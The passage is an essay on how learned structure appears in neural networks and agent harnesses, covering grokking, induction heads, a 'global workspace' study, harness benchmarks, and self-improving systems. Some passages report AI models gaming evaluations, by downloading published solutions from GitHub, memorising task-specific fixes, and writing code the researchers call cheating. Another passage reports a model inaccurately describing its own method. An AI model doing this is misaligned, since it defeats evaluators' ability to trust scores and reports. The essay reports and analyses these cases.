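sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

On the twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The first rule gives

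(−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

and the second gives

(−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is three o'clock.

The network then turns the angle back into a number by scoring every possible answer. The score is the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and *x* + *y*. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87 on a twelve-hour clock and 0.998 on a clock with 113 numbers. The network gets a clearer result by using several clocks at once, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. The table shows the sum of the scores from two twelve-hour clocks. The numbers from 0 to 12 go round once on the first clock and five times on the second.

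| Distance from the right answer | Once round | Five times round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The highest-scoring wrong answer now scores 1 below the right one, instead of 0.13 below. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five speeds, or frequencies, at which the numbers went round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

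The researchers checked this account by changing the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, the loss rose sharply. Removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been making the output slightly worse. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with trigonometric formulas fitted to those units, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. The network's first layer also contained a sixth frequency that later layers hardly used, so a researcher who looked only at that layer could easily have counted it as part of the mechanism.

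The saved copies show how the circuit developed. By about step 1,400 the network had memorised the sums it trained on, in effect as a lookup table, but it did badly on new ones. The clock circuit grew between steps 1,400 and 9,400, while the network still did badly on new sums. After that, the memorised sums faded and accuracy on new ones jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

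Training included weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so favours solutions that work with small parameters. The clock circuit needed smaller parameters than the memorised sums did. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the networks never switched from memorised sums to the circuit. Lower training error can't explain the switch, because the error on the training sums was already close to zero and stayed flat while the circuit grew. To explain why a structure is in a network, researchers therefore have to consider everything that training favours, as well as the error.

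Chance also has a role. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting values give some frequencies a head start. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that one-layer transformers used only a few frequencies, while a simpler type of network used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers. Changing the training settings could also lead to a different circuit, much as eyes evolved many times with different parts.

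This is still the clearest example of a network learning a compact procedure that nobody wrote. But the task was tiny and exact, and Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to decode a single-layer network.

### Copying from earlier text

Induction heads are a circuit found in language models of many sizes. An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information from earlier words to later ones. If a story has introduced a Professor Marchetti, induction heads help the model predict "Marchetti" when the word "Professor" appears again.

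Two attention heads in different layers can together predict that "Marchetti" will follow "Professor" if it did so earlier in the text. The first head attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "Marchetti" carries the information that it followed "Professor". When "Professor" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, finds earlier words whose record matches it and raises the probability that those words come next. This works even for names that weren't in the training data, because the induction head copies whatever came next last time.

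The second head has nothing to match without the first. But a record of the previous word is probably useful by itself, since two words predict the next word better than one. Training could therefore build the first head before the second existed, much as the light-sensitive patch evolved before the lens.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads in 2022. In models with at least two layers, the heads formed within a short period early in training, just as the models' use of earlier text improved sharply. One-layer models, which can't chain two heads, showed no such improvement until the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough. In small models, removing the heads took away much of the ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence that the heads produced this ability was mainly that they formed when it improved.

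In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt narrowed the claim by comparing the attention heads that help models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They found that most of this ability, especially in larger models, depended on heads that carry information about which task to do. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. As with many organs, the use that explains why a structure first appeared may not be its use in the finished model.

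### Addition by partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, and they seem to use a less tidy method than the clock circuit alone. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined several models, including two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that the models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual units responded to simple patterns, such as a number within a certain range or a result with a certain last digit, and each raised the scores of the answers that fit its pattern.

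Many weak rules can together produce an exact answer. For 226 − 68, if one unit boosts all answers from 150 to 180 and another boosts all answers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are boosted by both, and further units can separate these. Nikankin and colleagues found that a small share of the units in each layer accounted for most of the models' accuracy. Switching off the units whose patterns matched a particular problem reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of other important units. In a model with copies saved during training, the weak rules were the main source of correct answers from early on, so they were not left over from an earlier method that the model had stopped using.

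Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path computed an approximate sum of around 92. Another used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Together these results gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The path for the last digit contained a small lookup table, which had to cover only the 100 pairs of last digits rather than all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Children also memorise the sums of single digits. The entry for 6 and 9 was active in other settings too, such as when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume, although the text contained no request for a sum.

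Partial rules and angles may also be two descriptions of one mechanism. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three mid-sized language models represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles, one of which repeats every ten. One of the models was GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. A unit that uses the line would respond to a range of numbers, and one that uses the circle of ten would respond to a last digit. This makes the bag of rules look less arbitrary, though it doesn't turn the models' method into a single clean procedure.

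### Faults without a programmer

The faults that Yudkowsky attributed to hand-written code can also appear in learned structure. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. That account came from human explanations in its training text and did not describe what it had done. The method it had used was opaque to it, although no programmer had written that method.

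Networks can also learn the same operation twice. In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add either of two pairs of numbers, with each pair fed to its own inputs. One adding circuit could have served both pairs, but they found that the network used largely separate parameters for each. A programmer would write one function and call it twice. Yudkowsky's imagined creature, which had a separate reflex for every number it had to turn into 67, has the same problem on a larger scale.

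In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues made a broader criticism. They started with small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, by calculating the brightness of each point from its position. The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program produced variations of them. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

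The two networks' outputs looked almost identical, but their internal structures differed. In the evolved skull network, changing one connection could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, such changes mostly distorted the picture without regard to its parts, and the network did not represent the skull's left-right symmetry as a single fact. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

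They suspect that large models have the same fault and that it makes them worse at generalising and continuing to learn. The experiment can't establish this, because a network that only has to copy one picture of a skull gains nothing by representing the jaw as a distinct part, whereas a language model has to handle an enormous variety of text. Gradient descent also produced the clock circuit, which isn't obviously fractured or entangled.

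Learning can produce a collection of special cases when these are enough to satisfy the training objective. Training can fit far more of them than a programmer could list, and can test how they work together. This makes the result much more useful than a hand-written list, but not necessarily better organised.

### What makes specialised parts appear

Visitors to Picbreeder kept choosing pictures for new reasons, and a picture of a skull could descend from one that looked nothing like a skull. These changing goals may be one reason the evolved networks had parts that were better separated.

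Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this idea in simulations in 2005. They evolved small electronic circuits with four inputs. One goal was

(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

With this goal held constant, selection found circuits that worked but whose parts were hard to tell apart. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this formula and

(*a* XOR *b*) OR (*c* XOR *d*)

The circuits then developed one part for each XOR and a third part that combined their results. If *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, the first XOR gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the correct output is 0 under the first goal and 1 under the second. A modular circuit can adapt by changing only the third part, and the populations did so within a few generations.

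Switching between goals produced modular circuits only when the goals had subproblems in common, and the circuits lost their modular structure when the goal stopped changing. Kashtan and Alon got similar results with small neural networks that recognised patterns on the left and right of a tiny artificial retina.

In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson obtained modular networks on a version of the retina task while keeping the goal fixed. They penalised networks slightly for each connection, so selection favoured sparse wiring. This resembles the effect of weight decay on the clock circuit, where a penalty unrelated to the task also led to a better organised solution. But these were simulations of selection on very small systems, and they don't show that varied training text has the same effect on a language model.

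Designers can also divide a network into modules in advance, but they don't control what each will do. Mixtral, a language model released in December 2023, has eight experts in every layer, and a learned router sends each token to two of them. Its makers looked for experts that specialized in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found no obvious ones. The routing depended more on the text's syntax and form than on its subject.

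*The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) reviews networks that use many copies of one module. Ten copies of a 1,000-parameter module have only 1,000 parameters to learn, rather than the 10,000 of ten separate modules. Because the shared module has to work in every position, training tends to make it a generalist, though it can still do a special job at a given moment, depending on its input. In some simulated robots, a copy of the same module controls each part of the body, and such systems can adapt when a limb is missing or work in bodies they never trained on. Kvalsund and Lepperød acknowledge that little theory explains when this succeeds. The examples are also relevant to the dispute about modules in brains, because a part can behave as a specialist without having been built as one.

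### A shared workspace

If many circuits in a language model need the same information, the model has to store it in a form they can all use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported that several Claude models had developed such a form. The term "global workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared store whose contents are available to all of them. Anthropic's accompanying post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares the division between specialised processes and the shared store to the one between adjusting your posture as you read and planning where to go shopping.

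A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each piece of text, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which patterns in the list made the model likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer they calculated

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

Here *h* is the list at that layer and *h*(final) is the list at the last layer, for the same piece of text or a later one. The researchers averaged across a thousand texts to separate a general tendency to say a word from its use in one sentence. Multiplying *h* by *J* and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranking of words. They call this method the Jacobian lens. They call the patterns it picks out, in combinations of up to about 25, the J-space.

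The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity, but it has a large effect on reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens picked out "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of a set of two-step questions.

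This could have been a by-product of a fuller representation elsewhere. To test that, the researchers used another method to find the model's pattern for each intermediate idea, then split that pattern into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, but in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

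In other tasks, the J-space held information that the model did not use. While the model read a Spanish passage, the lens picked out "Spanish" whatever the task. Replacing that pattern with the one for "French" made the model say that the passage was in French and give "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore used the pattern to answer questions about the language, but not to continue the text.

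The J-space also makes the model less opaque to itself. To break lines of text at the right width, a model must track their length. The lens showed no trace of this count while the model was continuing a text, but showed numbers at 20 positions once someone asked for the length of a line. Information from an automatic process can therefore become available for a report, though Claude's description of how it does addition shows that this doesn't always happen.

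### Objections to the workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues studied models made by their own company, Anthropic, which invited outside researchers to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the workspace theory, called the result a landmark because it gives researchers a version of the theory whose mechanism they can test. They also noted that the division had emerged in training without anyone designing it. But they objected that the first draft did not show ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace that they observe in brains. They thought 25 items was a lot, too, since people can hold about three or four things in mind.

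The Anthropic team ran more experiments in reply. They fed models two country names mixed in varying proportions. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled on one country or the other. They also gave models long lists of unrelated words and found only about six of them in the J-space at a time, or one or two in any single layer. The 25 patterns mostly stand for different aspects of a few ideas. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to a limited capacity, but not that the limits are like those of a human brain.

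Butlin and colleagues raise a harder objection. They accept that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible, but argue that these might have little in common beyond the way the researchers found them. A method that looks for patterns with wide effects on later output will tend to find influential ones. A true workspace would need shared machinery that controls what gets in and passes it on.

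Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of such machinery in a small group of attention heads that pass J-space patterns from word to word. When they switched off these heads, which make up 1 per cent of those in the middle layers, the rate at which the model could report an idea they had planted in it fell from 54 to 9 per cent. The most likely next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions in ordinary text. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because averages over many patterns could hide heads that each pass on only a few patterns.

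Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now works at Google DeepMind, repeated the main experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and the results persuaded him that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. He regards the J-space as a rough approximation of this memory, since the lens can only find ideas that correspond to single entries in the model's vocabulary. He is less sure of the finer claims about its structure. His assessment seems right, because the exchange experiments are strong evidence for a shared store of intermediate results, but the resemblance to the brain's workspace depends on details that are still uncertain.

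### How close this comes to Yudkowsky's design

Yudkowsky expected designers to plan a mind as a set of specialised subsystems, in which concepts combine into thoughts and thoughts follow one another in deliberation. Parts of that description fit trained networks. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The same pattern for "France" could serve questions about the country's capital, language or continent, and replacing it with the pattern for "China" changed all three answers. The swap was less reliable across a larger set of such questions, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

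The specialised subsystems are missing, or at least nobody has found them. Gurnee and colleagues report no evidence of clearly separate modules outside the J-space, and the J-space is not a separate component either, because the same units also carry everything else. The parts also depend on each other less than the parts of an eye do. With the strongest J-space patterns removed, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

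Nanda offers a hypothesis for how training could have produced a common format. Circuits that write information and circuits that read it have to use the same pattern, and at first almost any pattern would work. But the model already has a fixed pattern for outputting each word. If many small training steps push slightly towards that pattern and otherwise in random directions, the random parts cancel and the common part grows. This process needs no foresight, because being able to output the word is useful from the start.

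Deliberation, Yudkowsky's highest level, takes place partly outside the network. Removing J-space patterns hurt Sonnet 4.5's results on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps hold the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to carry.

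## Hand-written code around a learned model, and code the model writes

A language model that writes out its working can use the text as extra memory, but it can't open a file or run a program by itself. In an AI agent, ordinary software called a harness does this for it. The harness sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools. When the model's reply contains a request such as "list the files in this folder", the harness carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on time or cost. The harness must also shorten the conversation when it outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once.

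Suppose someone asks an agent to sort 4,000 photographs of butterflies by species. The harness can provide general tools, such as a file system, a calculator and a command line, which would be just as useful for sorting invoices. Its programmer can also write a workflow, a fixed series of steps for this kind of job: crop each picture, ask the model for the species, ask again if the answer is uncertain, and move the file. Or the model can write its own program to move the files, run it, and correct it if something goes wrong.

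Yudkowsky's criticism of special-purpose code doesn't apply to general tools, because people can specify exactly what such a tool should do. A workflow is closer to what he criticized, because a programmer writes it by imagining how she would do the job, and it covers only the cases she thought of. But it doesn't leave out everything beneath the concept "butterfly", since a trained model processes each picture.

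### The same model in different harnesses

Harnesses used to make a large difference to how well a model could program. A common test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent must fix. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, solved 52.8 per cent of the problems with mini-SWE-agent, which provides little more than a command line, and 63.7 per cent with its maker's own harness. Gemini 3 Pro, released later that year, solved 74.2 and 76.2 per cent with the same two kinds of harness. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups.

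Most such comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once, although an agent's score varies from run to run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness typically changed 13 per cent of the outcomes, and so did running the same harness again.

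That is about 6 tasks out of 45. If each was equally likely to change in either direction, the typical difference between two total scores would be

√6 / 45 ≈ 5.4 percentage points

A harness that appears to be five points better on these tasks may not be better at all.

No harness was consistently ahead. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the seven models, solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hard tasks with every harness, but the choice mattered more for some other models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it didn't let the model continue when a reply reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks. The most expensive harness cost less than 10 per cent more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another.

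*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, differences between models 2.7 per cent, and differences between harnesses 0.3 per cent. The share for models is probably low because all three were strong and recent. Years of further work on a harness may not help much either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, all with the same model. Liu and Han report that scores did not improve significantly, while the agent's token use nearly doubled.

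A harness matters much more when the model is short of something it needs, such as context space. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a window of 20,480 tokens, which a few large files can fill. One version of the harness gave the model the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the window filled up and responded when the model repeated itself or stopped making progress. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Weaker models may also depend more on the choice of harness. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a harness called nanobot scored 10.3 points below the best one with Qwen 3.6-flash but only 2.1 points below it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

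### 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

The best-known harness effect of 2026 also involved memory. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores higher for using fewer moves. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the games in two harnesses. The table gives its scores and the cost of each test at four settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

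| Reasoning | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version.

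OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. It reported that the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its explanation.

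Astra gained 37 points mainly because the harness stopped discarding something the model had already worked out. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's own thinking, and neither of the added features contains anything about the games, so these results are not a triumph of hand-written code.

The 99.9 per cent also can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's widely quoted 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage had made this comparison. The like-for-like improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large. The Provider Adapter adds both features at once, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. Another company's model might gain more or less from them. ARC Prize still publishes both kinds of score. It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence,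 because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### A shell, a clock and one long session

Harnesses for machine-learning engineering, which means building a trained model for a particular dataset, had become especially elaborate. Some kept a tree of candidate programs and chose which branch to extend, while others divided the work among a team of agents. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested these additions one at a time, mostly with GLM 5.2. The tasks came from MLE-bench, which reuses old contests from the website Kaggle and awards an agent a medal if its entry would have earned one.

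They started with a model that could only write a complete program from a description of the data and try again after an error message. They then gave it a command line and files, so it could look at the data and run its own code. This made a bigger difference than anything else they tried. When they compared four ways of searching through candidate programs over 24 hours, the largest gap was 2.7 percentile points, small enough to be chance.

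Next they removed the outer search program. Their agent, Malena, works in one continuous session with a few extra tools for submitting entries, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. It won at least as many medals as any of the search methods. Further additions to Malena didn't help, and one seems to have hurt its results. When three copies shared a computer and could send each other messages, the share of contests with a medal fell from 55.7 to 33.3 per cent.

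With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5 per cent of 30 contests, compared with 47.1 per cent for the best of four published harnesses. A published harness scored higher than Malena only with the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, and that difference was within the margin of error. Malena cost more to run than some rivals because it sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Its language model cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for one of the multi-agent harnesses, although renting the graphics processor cost more than either.

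Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena, so they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals, and many of their margins of error are wide. Discussions of the old contests may also have been in the models' training data. But the records of what Malena did make the result plausible. It built one complete program, tried changes to it, reused what worked, and towards the end mostly combined its best models. Earlier designers had written this kind of search by hand, and the newer models had learned to do it without that code.

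### Workflows written by a model

Fixed workflows are still useful for narrower jobs. For *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) spent six weeks writing workflows by hand for 19 tasks, including financial questions, medical calculations and trip planning. They compared each workflow with an agent that had the same tools but chose its own steps. The workflows averaged 64 per cent correct and cost $0.70 per hundred questions, while the agent averaged 56 per cent and cost $1.66. The workflows did better on 12 of the 19. All the tests used DeepSeek-V3.1, an older model, so a newer agent might need less guidance.

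Kumar and colleagues then let a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write the workflows. It read the current program and a sample of its failures, proposed a revision, and kept it if accuracy improved. In the most successful version, a model had also used earlier attempts to choose the workflow's smaller steps. On eight tasks, these workflows averaged 76 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the hand-written ones.

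Most of that gain came from two planning tasks, where accuracy rose from 37 and 21 per cent to 100 per cent. On the other six, the averages were 68 and 63 per cent. The researchers also reported each learned workflow's highest score on the evaluation questions, which somewhat overstates how well the workflow would do on new ones.

Those two perfect scores came from programs that did not use a language model. Gemini had written ordinary code, sometimes hundreds of steps long, that extracted names and times from the question and then searched for a valid plan. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a kind of cheating, since they wanted workflows that a person could follow. Such code would probably fail if someone phrased the questions differently. But most of it worked on new questions of the same type, and a hand-written search is arguably the right way to fit meetings into a day.

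Another of their methods reduces the danger of unforeseen cases. A model writes a small program to replace one step of a workflow, and the program can return no answer, in which case the workflow calls a language model instead. The program handles routine cases with little computation, provided that it correctly identifies them. The researchers kept a replacement only if it rarely gave a wrong answer on examples they had set aside.

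### Harnesses that evolve

The same idea can apply to a whole harness. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), for example, an agent reads the code, scores and records of earlier harnesses and writes a new one. Researchers call this harness evolution, although the changes are not random, because the model making them has read about the earlier failures.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether evolving a harness works better than using the same effort for repeated attempts. They used 89 command-line tasks and allowed each method five rounds. The model solved 68.2 per cent of the tasks with the original harness and 67.4 per cent with the evolved one. Making five attempts with the original harness and letting the model choose the best raised the score to 72.3 per cent. When the methods could check their answers against the tests, repeated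 attempts reached 82.0 per cent and the evolved harness 69.7 per cent.

Evolution was more successful on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where revising the harness separately for each game improved results by 80 per cent over revising the attempts alone. In an unfamiliar game, the agent can store what it learns in the harness, and it gets frequent feedback on whether a change helped.

An evolved harness can also memorise the tasks it evolved on. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, examined the memory of a harness that had evolved without restrictions on a set of SWE-bench tasks. They found it full of recipes for particular tasks, such as a note on how to repair django-13158. Such notes raise the score on tasks the system has already seen but are useless elsewhere, like the sums the network memorised before it learned to add on a clock.

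Zhang and colleagues prevented this with a rule that no edit may name a task, a test or a private part of the program under repair. Each lesson must also include the conditions under which it applies. With the rule in place, the memory contained advice such as tracing a wrong value to the function that produces it and fixing it there. Their system, HarnessCompass, also asks the agent what it found hard to use, and revises the code and the written advice separately before merging them.

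It evolved on 50 tasks, and the researchers tested it on the other 450.

| Harness for GPT-5.4 | 50 tasks used for evolution | 450 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| An earlier evolution method | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The earlier method lost most of its gain on unseen tasks, while HarnessCompass kept about three-quarters of its gain. The finished harness also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0 to 73.8 per cent over all 500 tasks, though it made the model worse on two of the larger groups of tasks. These results look better than those of Wang and colleagues partly because Zhang and colleagues began with a bare command line and turned off the model's extended reasoning, which left more room for improvement.

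The rule against memorising is a very general hand-written instruction. It acts as an inductive bias because it makes the system favour lessons that could apply to programs it has never seen.

### Who can claim the hybrids

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic programs, which can apply a rule exactly to any value. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated this "neurosymbolic" approach, because they did better when they could write and run Python code. A network that multiplies two twenty-digit numbers without running code will often get a digit wrong, while Python gives the exact answer. Stockfish is also a hybrid, since it combines a learned evaluation with hand-written search.

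The history of mathematical AI supports both Marcus and his opponents. In 2024, DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of formal languages. People translated the problems into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. A year later, models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard without this help, reading the problems in English and writing ordinary proofs, much as Sutton would have predicted. Lean is still valuable for checking proofs that no person has time to read.

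Marcus argues convincingly about what kind of processing an agent needs. His case is a much weaker defence of the work Lenat's staff did, because nobody has to write down the knowledge that a modern agent puts into its Python programs. Most of the surviving hand-written code is either a general tool or a safeguard.

Liu and Han had to add such a safeguard to their own experiment. In early runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in 71 per cent of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the connection. A more capable model would still have needed the block, since it might be even better at finding the solution. Companies also keep fixed workflows for reasons largely unrelated to a model's ability. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey of agents in commercial use, which found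 that most follow hand-written steps because their owners want predictable behaviour and costs.

### When the model is the programmer

ARC Prize also tested Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, which lets a model run its own programs, and Astra wrote a good deal of special-purpose code there. In a maze game with guards, it wrote four programs that would be no use in a different game. The first found routes, the second handled fighting, the third predicted where the patrols would go, and the fourth compared those predictions with what happened on the screen.

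The usual objections to such code are weaker here. Astra could read its programs, so they were not opaque to it as a thermostat's method is to the thermostat. It wrote them from what it had just learned about the game, so they were not isolated either. The code could still break easily, but this mattered less because Astra could rewrite a program within minutes if a patrol did something unexpected. Astra's own parameters, which produced the code, remained as opaque to it as before.

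AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies this to problems that can take much longer. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the result. AlphaEvolve gives a Gemini model some of the best versions so far with their scores, and the model proposes changes. The scoring program tests each new version, and AlphaEvolve saves the successful ones for use in later rounds.

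One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. Because a large table can be divided into blocks and the method applied again to each block, the saving accumulates. For tables of 1,024 rows and columns, which take five such rounds, the ratio is

(48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90

or about 10 per cent fewer multiplications.

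AlphaEvolve also wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. DeepMind's researchers preferred the formula to training a network for the task because it performed better and because engineers could understand it, predict what it would do and correct it. A learned system thus wrote the kind of code that people had written by hand for decades, with the same advantages.

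All of this depends on a good test. A program can count multiplications or idle computers, but nobody can write one that reliably scores a theory of history.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

A system that can rewrite code might also rewrite its own. Yudkowsky calls self-improvement strong if the changes also make the improving process more intelligent, and weak if they don't. Even weak self-improvement can speed up, as human culture did, because new knowledge makes more knowledge easier to acquire.

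He expected the change from one to the other to be gradual. Any part that an AI improves becomes partly its own product, and a later, better version of the AI may be able to improve that part again. While the AI controls only a few parts, this feedback should be small. He also warned that self-improvement would not be an easy way to get intelligence from an unintelligent start.

A simple formula shows why the size of the feedback matters. Suppose that an improvement of size *g* enables the system to find another of size *kg*, which leads to one of size *k*²*g*, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

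*g* + *kg* + *k*²*g* + … = *g* / (1 − *k*)

With *k* = 0.2, the feedback adds a quarter to the original gain. With *k* = 0.9, it multiplies the gain by ten, and at 1 or above the sum grows without limit. In reality *k* would change, probably falling as the easy improvements ran out, unless the system also became better at finding hard ones.

AlphaEvolve's work on mathematics is weak self-improvement, because its store of programs grows while the Gemini model stays the same. But it also found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by 1 per cent. Since AlphaEvolve can use later Gemini models, this is a small amount of strong self-improvement.

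The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that edits the code of its own harness. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, but this one relies on tests. It keeps a collection of earlier versions, picks one, lets it propose a change to itself, and adds the result to the collection if it still works. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Progress was slower in a control experiment where the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents had also become better at improving agents.

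The underlying language model never changed, which limits how far this can go. By 2026 strong models were gaining little from a better harness on similar tasks, so a system that can rewrite only its harness may soon run out of useful changes. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes one way past this limit, which is to also train the parameters of the model that edits its own harness. On a text classification task, its 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as *Meta-Harness*, which relies on a much larger model to propose the changes.

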